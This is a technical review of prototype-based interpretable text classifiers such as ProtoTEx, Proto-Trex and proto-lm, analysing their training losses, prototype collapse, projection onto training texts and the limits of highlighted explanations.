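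The symmetry is contrived. If real embeddings form tight, well-separated groups, about as many as there are prototypes, one arrangement should have clearly lower clustering losses than the others, but many arrangements will have almost the same loss when a class is one diffuse cloud. The encoder is also usually trained at the same time as the prototypes. In ProtoTEx, the second clustering loss moves the text embeddings towards the prototypes, which start from random values, so some of the groups may exist because of where the prototypes started.

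The losses can also constrain the prototypes less than they appear to. In proto-lm, Xie and colleagues penalise the average squared distance between a text and the $K$ farthest prototypes of its own class. If $K$ equals the number of prototypes per class, that average depends only on the sum of the prototypes and the sum of their squared lengths. These two quantities also fix the class scores in the squared-distance head, so the loss is the same for the original prototypes and the rotated ones. Over a whole class of texts, the loss is smallest when all the prototypes are at the class average.

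Xie and colleagues came close to testing this. They tried seven values of $K$, from 1 to 500, with 500 prototypes per class on two sentiment datasets. The share of prototypes with a unique nearest training text was highest at $K = 1$ and fell considerably as $K$ grew, while accuracy rose slightly. They conclude that the model doesn't necessarily need unique prototypes to make accurate decisions, as one would expect from the algebra.

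Requiring non-negative weights rules out heads that combine large positive and negative weights, but it still allows many others. All three heads in the table have non-negative weights once the distances are negated, and so do both pairs of prototypes in the cosine example. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, 2023) also requires non-negative weights, in an image classifier.

Friedrich and colleagues found something similar in a trained model. They took an influential prototype from the negative class of their Yelp model, a complaint about customer service and safety features, and replaced it in several ways, retraining the last layer afterwards. Accuracy was 93.64% with the original prototype, 93.80% after they reinitialised it and training settled on a complaint about a delivery service, and 93.79% when a user replaced it with "They offer a bad service." Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same predictions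 on each review, and the other nine prototypes were unchanged. Still, the user could choose the text of an influential explanation without lowering measured accuracy, because the last layer's weights could adjust to it.

### Where the equivalence ends

With unsquared or inverted distances, the original and rotated heads make different predictions, because the square root or reciprocal of a sum doesn't split into separate terms that add up. For a review at (3,2), where the original head has a prototype, the unsquared distances to the positive prototypes sum to 2.24 in the original head and 3.16 in the rotated one. With reciprocals, the positive score at that point is infinite in the original head and 1.26 in the rotated one.

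With these functions, the scores have a kink (for the plain distance) or a spike (for the reciprocal) at each prototype's location. Two heads that agree on every possible embedding must therefore have their prototypes in the same places, except for any prototypes whose weights are equal for all classes. So the predictions determine the explanation in principle, but in practice the kink or spike can be detected only with texts close to the prototype. Far from all the prototypes, the scores are nearly linear, as the normalised distances showed, and very different heads can agree closely on all the texts in a dataset.

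A learned weight for each coordinate is not enough to remove a prototype layer's similarity to a linear layer. *This Reads Like That* (2023) uses such weights in its distance or cosine similarity so that the network can concentrate on the coordinates relevant to the task. If a linear layer follows, weighted cosine similarity still gives flat boundaries, because the coordinate weights can be absorbed into $v_k$. With weighted squared distance, the only non-linear part is again a term that all prototypes share. The coordinate weights can still change which training texts count as near, and therefore what the reader sees.

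Designs that don't compare every prototype with the same vector depart further from a linear layer. The word-level version of Proto-Trex forms groups of words, compares each prototype with every group, and keeps the best match. If its attention module selects eight words and prototypes have a length of four, there are 70 possible groups. One prototype may match the words about the food while another matches those about the waiters, so a linear head could not produce the same scores from a single embedding. If the model averaged over the groups instead of taking the best one, the score would be a linear function of one averaged vector. ProtoLens, by Wei and Zhu (2025), differs from a linear head in the same way because it extracts the relevant spans of text for each prototype.

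GAProtoNet's attention is non-linear for other reasons. The sigmoid transforms the scores non-linearly, dividing by their sum makes each prototype's share depend on the others, and the threshold removes prototypes abruptly, so a tiny change in the embedding can make the class scores jump. Any of these designs could in principle separate classes that a linear head on the pooled embedding can't. Experiments are needed to tell whether that improves accuracy when the encoder already does most of the separating.

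### How many prototypes a head needs

Xie and colleagues measured accuracy with between 100 and 1,400 prototypes, using RoBERTa-large as the encoder. Accuracy generally rose up to about 1,000 prototypes, then levelled off on some tasks and increased only slightly on others. They reason that adding prototypes makes the model more expressive until there are as many prototypes as dimensions in the encoder's vectors, which is 1,024 for RoBERTa-large. After that, more prototypes can't capture any more useful features.

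This explanation doesn't follow from the algebra in general. A linear classifier for two classes needs only one direction in the embedding space and a threshold along it, and two freely placed prototypes with squared distances can represent every such boundary. The seven tasks in Xie and colleagues' main comparison have at most five classes, so a linear classifier for them needs at most four directions. If proto-lm's similarity behaved like cosine or squared distance, a head with 100 prototypes could therefore have represented any linear classifier for these tasks, and increasing the number to 1,000 would not have added any.

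The proto-lm head is non-linear because it inverts the distance to each prototype. Each new prototype adds a spike in a new place that no combination of the others can reproduce, so the head's expressiveness keeps growing past 1,024 prototypes, whatever the dimension of the encoder's vectors. If the head were linear, its expressiveness would stop increasing long before 1,000 prototypes.

Using 1,024 prototypes would be right in one case, where the prototypes hardly move during training. A head with fixed, random prototypes receives only the embedding's similarities to them, so each additional prototype adds information about one more direction of the embedding, until all 1,024 are covered. Judging by the training details, this may be close to what happened. Xie and colleagues start each prototype coordinate at a random value between 0 and 1, and train for at most 40 epochs with the Adam optimiser,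 a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.000003. On IMDb, which has 25,000 training reviews, 40 epochs is about 7,800 updates. Adam usually changes a parameter by no more than roughly the learning rate per update, so a coordinate could move only about 0.02 over the whole of training. If the prototypes had the same learning rate as everything else, they would have stayed close to their random starting points.

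The encoder was also training, so it could have learned to put the relevant information into the directions that 100 prototypes cover. ProtoTEx matched its baseline with 20 prototypes on BART-large, whose vectors also have 1,024 coordinates. Repeating the experiment on RoBERTa-base, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, would test Xie and colleagues' explanation directly. If it is right, accuracy should stop rising at around 800 prototypes instead of 1,000. They report the experiment only for RoBERTa-large.

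## Training the prototypes and the encoder

Many sets of prototypes can produce the same predictions, so fitting the labels doesn't determine where the prototypes end up. Designers therefore add terms to the training loss, the number that training reduces. Most of these terms depend on distances between prototypes and encoded texts. Such a term can move a prototype towards a text if the training step updates the prototype, or move the text towards the prototype if the step updates the encoder.

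### Keeping prototypes and texts close

Das and colleagues train ProtoTEx on a weighted sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{ce} + \lambda_1 L_{p1} + \lambda_2 L_{p2}$$

$L_{ce}$ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which falls as the model gives the correct class a higher probability. The other two are average squared distances, over the $m$ prototypes and over the $n$ training texts:

$$L_{p1} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{i} \lVert p_j - x_i \rVert^2, \qquad L_{p2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \lVert x_i - p_j \rVert^2$$

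$L_{p1}$ is small when every prototype has a text nearby, and $L_{p2}$ is small when every text has a prototype nearby. Suppose a class has two texts, at 0 and 10 on a line. With two prototypes, both at 0, $L_{p1}$ is 0 but $L_{p2}$ is 50, because the text at 10 has no prototype near it. With three prototypes, at 0, 10 and 1,000, $L_{p2}$ is 0 but $L_{p1}$ is about 327,000, because the third prototype is far from both texts.

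The training loss for Li's image network had a fourth term, which penalised errors in reconstructing the image from its vector. Das and colleagues dropped this term because it made training unstable.

The formula for $L_{p1}$ takes the minimum over all the training texts, roughly 15,000 sentences here, but training uses batches of 20, balanced between the two classes. At each step, a prototype therefore moves towards the nearest of about ten sentences of its class. Over many batches, this probably draws it into a crowded region of the class rather than onto any single sentence.

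### Separating the classes

Neither of ProtoTEx's distance terms pushes anything away. In proto-lm, Xie and colleagues combine a pull towards a text's own class with a push from the others. For a text $x$ and a whole number $K$, the two terms are:

$$L_{coh} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{K \text{ farthest, own class}} \lVert x - p_j \rVert^2, \qquad L_{sep} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{K \text{ nearest, other classes}} \lVert x - p_j \rVert^2$$

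In the worked example, the restaurant-style review at (1,2) had squared distances of 1 and 4 to the positive prototypes and 8 and 10 to the negative ones. With $K = 1$, the cohesion term is 4 and the separation term is −8, so training pulls the review and the farther positive prototype together and pushes the review and the nearer negative prototype apart. With $K = 2$, the terms are 2.5 and −9, and all four prototypes contribute to them.

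The weights of the three terms add up to one. On all seven tasks in the main comparison, the best setting gave cross-entropy a weight of 0.1 to 0.3 and split the rest equally between the other two. Xie and colleagues also varied the cross-entropy weight from 0 to 1 on IMDb. Accuracy peaked at 0.3, followed by a drop at higher weights, which they attribute to less representative prototypes. Another possible reason is that an inverted distance hardly changes while a text is far from a prototype, so cross-entropy would give the encoder only a weak signal until the distance terms had brought the text and prototype closer.

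Together, the two distance terms don't guarantee that prototypes stay near texts. In a simple example, the texts of one class are at 1, those of the other are at −1, and each class has one prototype. If each prototype is at the same point as its class's texts, cohesion plus separation is 0 − 4 = −4. If the prototypes move to 10 and −10, the sum falls to 81 − 121 = −40. Cross-entropy and the small learning rate presumably limit this drift. Xie and colleagues found on two datasets that proto-lm's prototypes were about as close to their nearest training texts as ProtoTEx's were.

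They also report that training on SST-5, a sentiment dataset with five classes, converged faster and to a lower loss when cohesion and separation had equal weights. If they plotted the weighted total, the lower loss means little, because the separation term is negative and changing its weight changes the total even when the vectors don't change.

### The printed loss of Proto-Trex

Friedrich and colleagues add five weighted terms to cross-entropy. Four of them use similarity (the cosine or the negated distance). The formulas they print don't match the aims they state:

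| Term | Stated aim | What the printed formula selects | What the aim requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Texts close to prototypes of their own class | The least similar prototype of that class | The most similar one |
| Separation | Texts far from prototypes of other classes | The least similar prototype of another class | The most similar one |
| Distribution | A prototype near every training text | For each prototype, the least similar text | For each text, the most similar prototype |
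| Diversity | Prototypes far from one another | For each prototype, the least similar prototype | The most similar other prototype |

The error seems to come from converting ProtoPNet's loss from distances to similarities. That loss takes minima over distances, and the smallest distance corresponds to the largest similarity, so the conversion requires both flipping the sign and replacing the minimum with a maximum. The printed formulas flip the sign but keep the minimum. Friedrich and colleagues write that they replace each distance minimisation with a similarity maximisation, so they clearly intended to use the maximum.

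The distribution term also doesn't match its stated aim, because it averages over prototypes, like ProtoTEx's $L_{p1}$, while the aim is that of $L_{p2}$. The appendix repeats the minima for the sentence-level model. The diversity term there compares a prototype only with prototypes outside one class, although the main text says the term is especially useful for keeping several prototypes of the same class apart.

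On the example review, the printed clustering term would pull in the positive prototype at (3,2), the farther of the two. proto-lm's cohesion term does the same with $K = 1$. Xie and colleagues contrast their loss with Proto-Trex's on this point, so they evidently read the formula as Friedrich and colleagues meant it. The published lists of prototypes aren't enough to tell which version ran. Each of the four lists, for two encoders on two datasets, contains ten different texts, which rules out complete collapse but little else.

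The fifth term adds up the absolute values of the last layer's weights. This penalty tends to drive small weights to zero, so that fewer prototypes affect each class. One weight of 4 adds as much to the loss as four weights of 1, so the penalty does not specifically discourage relying too much on one prototype, although Friedrich and colleagues hope it will. It is also very weak. With its coefficient of 0.001, the weight of 8.07 in the Yelp example adds only 0.008 to the loss.

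Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, use both of ProtoTEx's distance terms and a simpler diversity term that increases the average distance between prototypes. This average can be large even when some prototypes coincide. Four prototypes at 0, 0, 10 and 10 have an average distance of 6.67, while four spaced evenly from 0 to 10 have an average of 5.56, so the term gives a better score to two pairs of duplicates than to four distinct prototypes. A term based on the distance from each prototype to its nearest neighbour, as Friedrich and colleagues apparently intended, would give the better score to the even spacing.

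### ProtoTEx's interleaved algorithm

Das and colleagues describe two ways of training. The simple version has no negative prototype and updates the encoder, the prototypes and the linear layer together on the full loss. The interleaved version, which they use for the final model, alternates between two kinds of update:

1. Set the prototypes and the linear layer to small random values. Das and colleagues want the prototypes to start "blind" to the training data, so that they can discover patterns on their own.
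2. Keep the encoder and linear layer fixed and choose one class. For each batch, compute the distances between sentences of that class and its prototypes, normalise them, and update only those prototypes to reduce $L_{p1}$.
3. Keep the prototypes fixed and choose one class. For each batch, compute cross-entropy from the distances to all the prototypes, add $L_{p2}$ for the chosen class, and update the encoder and linear layer.
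4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, stopping early according to the macro F1 on validation data.

Handling one class at a time lets the sentences without propaganda cluster around the negative prototype. The method sets the distance between a sentence and any prototype of another class to infinity, so that it is never the minimum. This masking presumably comes after normalisation, because a single infinite distance would make the mean infinite. Normalising within one class would also fail, because the negative class has only one prototype, and subtracting the mean from a single distance always gives zero.

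In this algorithm, the cross-entropy classification loss updates the encoder and the linear layer but not the prototypes, and $L_{p2}$ updates only the encoder. The prototypes move only in step 2, towards the encodings of the nearest sentences in their class. So nearly all the learning about propaganda takes place in the encoder.

The published settings leave the schedule unclear. Das and colleagues give $\delta = 1$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 0.9$, where $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are the numbers of passes over the data in steps 2 and 3. A pass count of 0.9 makes no sense, so the symbols $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are probably swapped. Sourati and colleagues use 0.9 as a loss weight and cite Das and colleagues as one reason. With $\delta = 1$, the printed rule for alternating classes would select the same class every time, so the other class's prototypes would never move. The code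 presumably alternates in some other way. Even if it doesn't, the model might work, because step 3 would still move that class's sentences toward its stationary prototypes.

### Collapse

Prototypes collapse when many of them settle near the same few texts. The classifier may still be accurate, but its explanations repeat the same examples. Das and colleagues measured this by listing the five nearest training texts for each of the 20 prototypes, for a total of 100 entries. These included 17 distinct texts without instance normalisation and 88 with it, and almost all of the 88 were listed for only one prototype.

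Even 17 is close to the worst case of ten, which would have occurred if the 19 propaganda prototypes had shared five texts and the negative prototype had five others.

This can happen because, in the interleaved algorithm without normalisation, neither $L_{p1}$ nor $L_{p2}$ pushes two coinciding prototypes apart. $L_{p1}$ is zero if all the prototypes of a class sit on the same sentence. $L_{p2}$ would then be large, and in joint training it could draw one of them away. In the interleaved algorithm, $L_{p2}$ changes only the encoder, so training can reduce it by moving the sentences to where the prototypes already are.

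Random initialization may make this problem worse. If the prototypes begin as small vectors and the embeddings are much longer, each distance depends mostly on the embedding's squared length, so the text with the shortest embedding is the nearest to almost every prototype. $L_{p1}$ would then pull nearly all of them in the same direction from the first step.

Das and colleagues don't explain in detail why normalisation helps, but one possible reason is that the normalised distances for a sentence add up to zero, so the prototypes can't all have low distances to the same sentence. To reduce the normalised $L_{p1}$, each prototype must be closer to some sentence than the other prototypes are. The lowest possible value is about −4.36 (minus the square root of 19), when one prototype is close and the other 19 are equally far away. However, the normalised term measures only relative closeness,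 so it no longer ensures that a prototype is near any text.

A count of distinct texts doesn't show whether they differ in meaning, but some other evidence suggests that they do. The propaganda dataset labels 18 techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to authority, but the model trains only on whether a sentence contains propaganda. Das and colleagues found that sentences using different techniques were still nearest to different mixes of prototypes.

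In proto-lm, the setting $K$ is supposed to keep the prototypes diverse. Xie and colleagues found that as $K$ grows, the number of unique prototypes falls and accuracy rises slightly, which they describe as a minor trade-off between interpretability and performance. They attribute the drop in unique prototypes to a larger $K$ drawing more prototypes towards each text.

The cohesion term favours collapse onto the class average at every $K$. The average distance to the $K$ farthest prototypes is never smaller than the average distance to all of them, and the two are equal when every prototype sits at the class average. A small $K$ may preserve variety only because each text then moves few prototypes. With 500 prototypes per class and $K = 1$, this term moves only one prototype per text, so most can stay near their random starting points and differ from one another without having learned anything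 distinctive.

### A readout layer advertised as collapse-free

Cirrincione and Kumar (2026), in *Collapse-Free Prototype Readout Layer for Transformer Encoders*, claim a mathematical guarantee against this problem. A readout layer summarises an encoder's output, as pooling does. Theirs, called DDCL-Attention, gives each embedding $x$ a share $q_k$ of every prototype:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert x - p_k \rVert^2 / T}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x - p_j \rVert^2 / T}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_k q_k\, p_k$$

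The temperature $T$ sets how evenly the shares are spread, and it falls during training so that they gradually sharpen. In the training algorithm, the classifier reads the mixture $\mu$. (The layer can also add $x$ back to a transformed copy of the mixture. A classifier reading that sum would no longer depend on the prototypes alone.)

The added loss is the average squared distance to the prototypes, weighted by the shares. Cirrincione and Kumar split it into a reconstruction term and a diversity term $V$. The exact identity for one embedding is:

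$$\sum_k q_k \lVert x - p_k \rVert^2 = \lVert x - \mu \rVert^2 + \underbrace{\sum_k q_k \lVert p_k - \mu \rVert^2}_{V}$$

The paper gives the reconstruction term as the squared distance to the nearest prototype, which is not generally equal to the correct term, $\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2$. For example, with $x$ at 0 and equally weighted prototypes at −1 and 1, the weighted distance on the left-hand side is 1. The correct right-hand side is 0 + 1 = 1, but the paper's version gives 1 + 1 = 2.

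The experiments couldn't have revealed this, because the training code computes $V$ as the weighted average distance minus the smallest distance and then checks that it isn't negative. An average can never be below its smallest member, so the experiments were certain to report no violations.

A bigger problem is that the effect has the opposite sign from the one Cirrincione and Kumar describe. They call the gradient of $V$ a separation force, but $V$ measures how spread out the prototypes are, and training reduces the loss that contains it. In the example, a step of gradient descent on $V$ moves the prototypes at −1 and 1 towards each other.

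Their global theorem does rule out exact collapse, because it adds another term to the loss, the sum of inverse squared distances between all pairs of prototypes. This term goes to infinity as two prototypes meet, so they can't meet if the total loss starts finite and never rises. The proof assumes continuous, idealised training and shares that always match the current distances, and it guarantees only that the distances stay above zero. Two prototypes could still end up extremely close, with the same five nearest texts.

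Under another theorem, training an encoder and prototypes together is locally stable if the encoder learns sufficiently slowly compared with the prototypes, provided that the prototypes would converge quickly for a fixed encoder. Cirrincione and Kumar can't compute the required ratio of encoder to prototype learning rates, so they recommend 0.01 to 0.1 from experience. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the separation between prototypes collapsed to near zero within 50 epochs when the learning rates were equal, but kept growing at ratios of 0.1 or less. The encoder was a simple projection of the images, so the result is weak evidence about transformers.

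All the text experiments use a frozen BERT. On SST-2, a two-class sentiment dataset, the layer reached an accuracy of 0.867 with two prototypes, compared with 0.861 for logistic regression on the CLS vector. The similar accuracies are unsurprising because, with two prototypes, each prototype's share is a sigmoid of a linear function of the layer's input vector, which is the same form as logistic regression.

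On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts on 20 topics, the prototype layer grouped texts without labels less accurately than k-means, a standard clustering method (0.175 against 0.196). A two-level version reached an accuracy of 0.133, against 0.200 for k-means in that experiment.

When the layer compressed small photographs, 100% of prototypes were in use from the first epoch. However, a prototype counted as in use if its average share exceeded 0.01. With 64 prototypes, completely uniform shares would be about 0.016 each, so a fully collapsed layer would also score 100%. Cirrincione and Kumar acknowledge that in one run the shares did become nearly uniform, the separation between prototypes went to zero, and the reconstructed images came out grey. The practical suggestions, an explicit repulsion term and faster learning for the prototypes, may still be good, but these experiments don't establish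 that the layer avoids collapse.

### Frozen and trained encoders

The designs differ in which weights they train, and not every paper is clear about it:

| Model | Encoder | Trained above the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTEx | Trained, alternating with the prototypes | Prototypes, linear layer |
| Proto-Trex | Apparently frozen | Prototypes, linear layer |
| proto-lm | Probably trained | Token attention, prototypes, linear layer |
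| Models of Sourati and colleagues | Only the last layer trained | Prototypes, linear layer |
| DDCL-Attention, text tests | Frozen | Projection, prototypes, and a classifier where labels are used |

For Proto-Trex, Friedrich and colleagues write the loss as a minimisation over only the prototypes and the last layer's weights, and say they optimised "the prototype and classification module". Their base learning rate of 0.001 is more than 30 times ProtoTEx's 0.00003. A rate that high would suit new layers on a frozen encoder but would probably damage pretrained weights. In iProto-Trex, the interactive version, users can edit a prototype directly or suggest a text that an extra loss term pulls the prototype towards.

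Xie and colleagues write that proto-lm "can be trained end-to-end" on top of a fine-tuned model, but in describing their experiments they list only the token attention, the prototypes and the classification head as trained. They probably trained the encoder too. Their learning rate was so low that the prototypes and the last layer's weights would have stayed close to their starting values. If the encoder had been frozen, training would have barely changed the model, and its high accuracy would be hard to explain.

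Sourati and colleagues found that training didn't converge when they fine-tuned every encoder layer, so they froze all but the last. They did the same for their baselines, which keeps the comparison fair. Das and colleagues report no such problem with BART. This may be because they alternate updates, so each step has a fixed target, whereas joint training moves the text embeddings and prototypes at once. Neither group tested this explanation.

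Freezing the encoder affects what the prototypes can represent. The text embeddings stay where pretraining put them, so only the prototypes can move to reduce the distance terms. They can summarise groups that the encoder already formed, somewhat as k-means centroids do. If the encoder places reviews of the same kind of restaurant together whether they are favourable or not, a prototype there will have neighbours of both classes. Classification accuracy may drop, but the neighbours still reflect how the pretrained encoder groups texts.

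A trained encoder can create the groups itself. In ProtoTEx without normalisation, all three loss terms can be close to their minimum when the encoder maps all sentences of a class to a single point and the class's prototypes sit there too. Nothing in the loss preserves differences between sentences that share a label. If training went far in this direction, small remaining differences within a class would largely determine which sentence is nearest to a prototype and is shown to the reader as its example. Normalisation counters this by spreading the sentences over different prototypes, but it doesn't specify which sentences belong together.

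Proto-lm may be an extreme case. If its prototypes stay near their random starting values between 0 and 1, then with 500 prototypes per class and 1,024 coordinates, the average prototypes of two classes are only about 0.6 apart, while a typical prototype is about 9 from its class average. At large $K$, the distance terms pull the texts of the two classes apart along the line between those averages. The encoder can learn to classify accurately this way, even though the direction of the line is random and has no meaning. Training the same model from several random starts, and checking whether the same texts share a prototype each time, would show how much of the grouping comes from the texts.

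## Linking prototype vectors to readable text

A trained prototype is a vector of several hundred numbers. Most such vectors don't correspond to any sentence, so a model can't simply decode the prototype into words. Image models can enlarge a prototype's pattern until it covers part of a picture, but Xie and colleagues note that such methods don't transfer to language embeddings.

Every text design therefore borrows its words from the training set, either by projection or by displaying the texts nearest to an unmoved prototype.

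### Moving the vector onto a text

In sentence-level Proto-Trex, Friedrich and colleagues first train the prototypes freely, then move each one to the embedding of its nearest training text, and finally fine-tune only the last layer to suit the new positions. A similarity of 0.84 between an input and a prototype is then a similarity between two actual texts, both of which the reader can see.

Projection also changes the classifier. In the earlier worked example, the positive prototypes were at (1,1) and (3,2) and the negative ones at (−1,0) and (0,−1), each with a weight of −1 for its own class. Suppose the training review nearest to (1,1) is at (1,−1), two units away, and the other three prototypes already coincide with reviews. Projection then reduces the margin for the review at (1,2) from 13 to 5. The margin for a review at (0.5, 1.5) falls from 4 to −2, so its predicted class changes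 from positive to negative. Refitting the last layer can undo some of this, but it changes only the weights, because the prototypes are now fixed.

A projected prototype matches its text's embedding exactly only while the encoder stays fixed, because further training would change the embedding but not the prototype. Proto-Trex apparently freezes its encoder, and *This Reads Like That* also builds on embeddings from pretrained sentence encoders. During training, *This Reads Like That* periodically projects each prototype onto the nearest text of the same class, then holds the prototypes there for the last three epochs. This gives the other parameters several chances to adapt.

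Both models have a prototype projected onto the same film-review sentence, which begins "Plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted". With thousands of sentences available, this is unlikely to be chance. The sentence may be a good summary of what bad reviews have in common. It may also be a hub, a point that is the nearest neighbour of a large region of the space. If so, projection would move quite different prototypes onto it.

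### What projection costs

Friedrich and colleagues measured the cost for both of their sentence-level encoders. The figures are balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class), in percent, over five runs:

| Encoder | Dataset | Before projection | After projection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | Yelp | 94.13 ± 0.15 | 93.59 ± 0.16 | −0.54 |
| Sentence-BERT | Movie | 83.23 ± 0.05 | 80.05 ± 0.26 | −3.18 |
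| Sentence-BERT | Toxicity | 83.11 ± 0.19 | 73.19 ± 0.71 | −9.92 |
| CLIP | Yelp | 93.41 ± 0.08 | 87.16 ± 1.56 | −6.25 |
| CLIP | Movie | 73.62 ± 0.20 | 63.52 ± 0.66 | −10.10 |
| CLIP | Toxicity | 80.74 ± 0.01 | 67.75 ± 2.10 | −12.99 |

Projection causes only a small loss of accuracy for Sentence-BERT on Yelp, but the other losses are larger. On the toxicity data, Sentence-BERT's error rate rises from about 17% to 27%. In five of the six rows, projection accounts for most of the accuracy gap between Proto-Trex and the same encoder with an ordinary head.

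Results also vary much more between runs after projection, especially for CLIP. This may be because each run's prototypes are projected onto different texts, some of which suit the task better than others.

The large drops in accuracy may occur because projection restricts the directions a cosine head can take. Such a head is a linear classifier whose direction is a weighted sum of the prototypes. Before projection, training can place the prototypes anywhere, so the head can take any direction. Afterwards, the prototypes are fixed at the embeddings of ten training texts in a space of several hundred dimensions, and refitting can change only the weights. Accuracy falls if no weighted sum of those embeddings comes close to the best direction.

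If this explanation is right, projection should hurt performance less when there are more prototypes. Friedrich and colleagues used ten in every experiment, so their results don't test this. The explanation would also fit the pattern across datasets if toxic comments vary more than restaurant complaints, since five comments would then represent the toxic class poorly.

### Leaving the vector in place

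ProtoTEx and the word-level version of Proto-Trex don't project their prototypes onto training examples. Friedrich and colleagues found projection unsuitable for word-level vectors, which depend heavily on context, and use the nearest training example only to approximate the learned prototype in the explanation. Showing this example doesn't affect accuracy, but it isn't what the model compared with the input.

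How far off the display can be depends on the gap between the prototype $p$ and the embedding $t$ of the displayed text. For any input $x$,

$$\big|\,\lVert x - t\rVert - \lVert x - p\rVert\,\big| \le \lVert p - t\rVert$$

The input's distance to the displayed text can differ from its distance to the prototype by at most the gap between the two. In the example above, the gap for the prototype at (1,1) is 2. The review at (1,2) is 1 unit from this prototype but 3 units from its displayed text. The other positive prototype and its text are both 2 units from the review, so an explanation sorted by closeness to the prototypes would put the less similar text first. If the gap were 0.1, the first text would be at most 1.1 units from the review, and the order would be correct.

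Proto-lm also belongs in this group, although Xie and colleagues write that they "project" prototypes and cite ProtoPNet, which does replace the vectors. Their formula, however, assigns each prototype only the text of the nearest training encoding. They also measure the average distance between each prototype and the embedding of its text, which would be zero if they had replaced the vectors. Proto-lm therefore almost certainly classifies with the original prototypes, and its published accuracy doesn't include any accuracy loss from projection.

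Those remaining distances were much smaller than the ones Xie and colleagues got with ProtoPNet's loss. But they are averages of normalised distances, so a reader can't tell from them whether a particular gap is large enough to change which text should come first.

Proto-lm also limits its search to training texts of the prototype's own class. If the nearest training text belongs to another class, the explanation omits it, although it would be a useful warning that the prototype lies in a region where classes mix.

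### Why the nearest text can be far away

A search for the text nearest to a prototype always returns a result, even when no text is close to the prototype, which can happen for several reasons.

The most benign reason a prototype may have no near match is that a good summary of a group needn't closely resemble any one member. Suppose a class has many texts, and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The average of their normalised embeddings then has a similarity of about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with each text. A prototype at that average is closer to each text than the texts are to one another, but no text is a near match. Displaying one of the texts makes the prototype look more specific than it is. Projecting the prototype onto one text lowers its similarity to all the others from about 0.71 to 0.5.

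The training loss can also push prototypes into regions with no text. Separation did this in the example where two prototypes drifted to 10 and −10. Diversity terms can do it too, because they push prototypes apart regardless of where the text is. In proto-lm, the prototypes may also still be close to their random starting points.

Xie and colleagues describe each prototype as a soft clustering of the whole training set, in which a text's share is inversely proportional to its distance from the prototype. By that description, a single displayed text represents very little of the prototype. If one of IMDb's 25,000 training reviews were half as far from the prototype as each of the others, its share would be 2 in 25,001, or 0.008%.

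One questionnaire for human annotators shows what such matches look like. For the input "could easily be called the best korean film of 2002", the five matches include "of masterpiece", "utterly absorbing" and "the film 's intimate camera work". All five are favourable, but a reader can't tell whether "of masterpiece" is close to its prototype or only closer than the rest. Printing each distance beside the text, along with the typical distance between two training texts, would show this with little extra work.

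### Comparing parts of a text

A review can praise one thing and criticise another. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a film with stunning visuals and a predictable plot, where a prototype for whole reviews might capture only the general sentiment. Its model compares each prototype with its own span of the text. *ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) splits documents at commas and semicolons because its hotel reviews can carry several labels at once.

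The designs differ in what they compare with a prototype and in what they show:

| Design | Compared with a prototype | Text the encoder reads to produce it | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level Proto-Trex | The vectors of a group of words | Whole text | The nearest group of words in the training set, highlighted in its sentence |
| proto-lm | Weighted average of all token vectors | Whole text | The nearest training text, with high-attention tokens marked |
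| *This Reads Like That* | One embedding per text | Whole text | The prototype's training text, with important words marked in both texts |
| ProtoLens | One span for each prototype | The span alone | The span and three training sentences near the prototype |
| ProtoSiTex | Each unit between punctuation marks | Apparently the unit alone | Similar training units and a generated summary |

The third column matters most for how literally a reader can take a highlighted phrase.

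### What a highlighted word's vector contains

Each self-attention step mixes information from surrounding words into a word's vector. Suppose one coordinate tracks food and another tracks approval, with "food" at (1, 0), "lovely" at (0, 1) and "cold" at (0, −1). In "food was lovely", a step that keeps 70% of "food" and takes 30% from "lovely" changes the vector for "food" to (0.7, 0.3). In "food was cold", the same proportions give (0.7, −0.3).

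A prototype for praise of food, at (1, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the first vector and 0.37 with the second. The highlighted word would be "food" in both cases, although the difference in similarity comes entirely from another word. A real encoder repeats such steps over a dozen or more layers, so by the end a word's vector can carry information from anywhere in the text. Even in GPT-2, which processes text only from left to right, the vectors for a group of words near the end of a review may carry information from nearly all of it.

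A highlighted span marks the position of the vector that matched the prototype, but not all the text that shaped that vector. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge in passing that the long-range information in the embeddings "cannot be visualized easily".

### Word groups in Proto-Trex

The word-level version of Proto-Trex matches each prototype with a group of words, and trying every possible group takes a lot of computation. A text of 40 tokens, the longest that Friedrich and colleagues kept, has 91,390 possible groups of four.

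The simpler solution is a sliding window, which considers only neighbouring words and leaves 37 groups for such a text. The window can also have gaps between its words so that it reaches further. The alternative is the extra attention layer, which first narrows the text to eight words but still passes on the encoder's own vectors.

The sliding window was more accurate than the attention layer on Yelp with all three encoders tested: 92.10% against 89.66% for BERT, 95.32% against 94.16% for GPT-2, and 92.71% against 91.09% for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It also gave more readable explanations because it selects adjacent words, while the attention layer tended to pick punctuation and stop words such as "the".

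Friedrich and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that punctuation and stop words have some of the most context-specific vectors. A full stop means almost nothing by itself, so most of what its vector contains may come from the rest of the review. Selecting it could therefore be sensible for classification, even though a reader learns nothing from seeing it highlighted. The window's highlights are easier to read, but their vectors come from the same encoder and contain context in the same way, so readability alone doesn't make them a more complete account of what the model used.

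### Token attention in proto-lm

Proto-lm highlights the tokens with the most weight in the average it uses as its pooled embedding. It does not compare prototypes to parts of a text.

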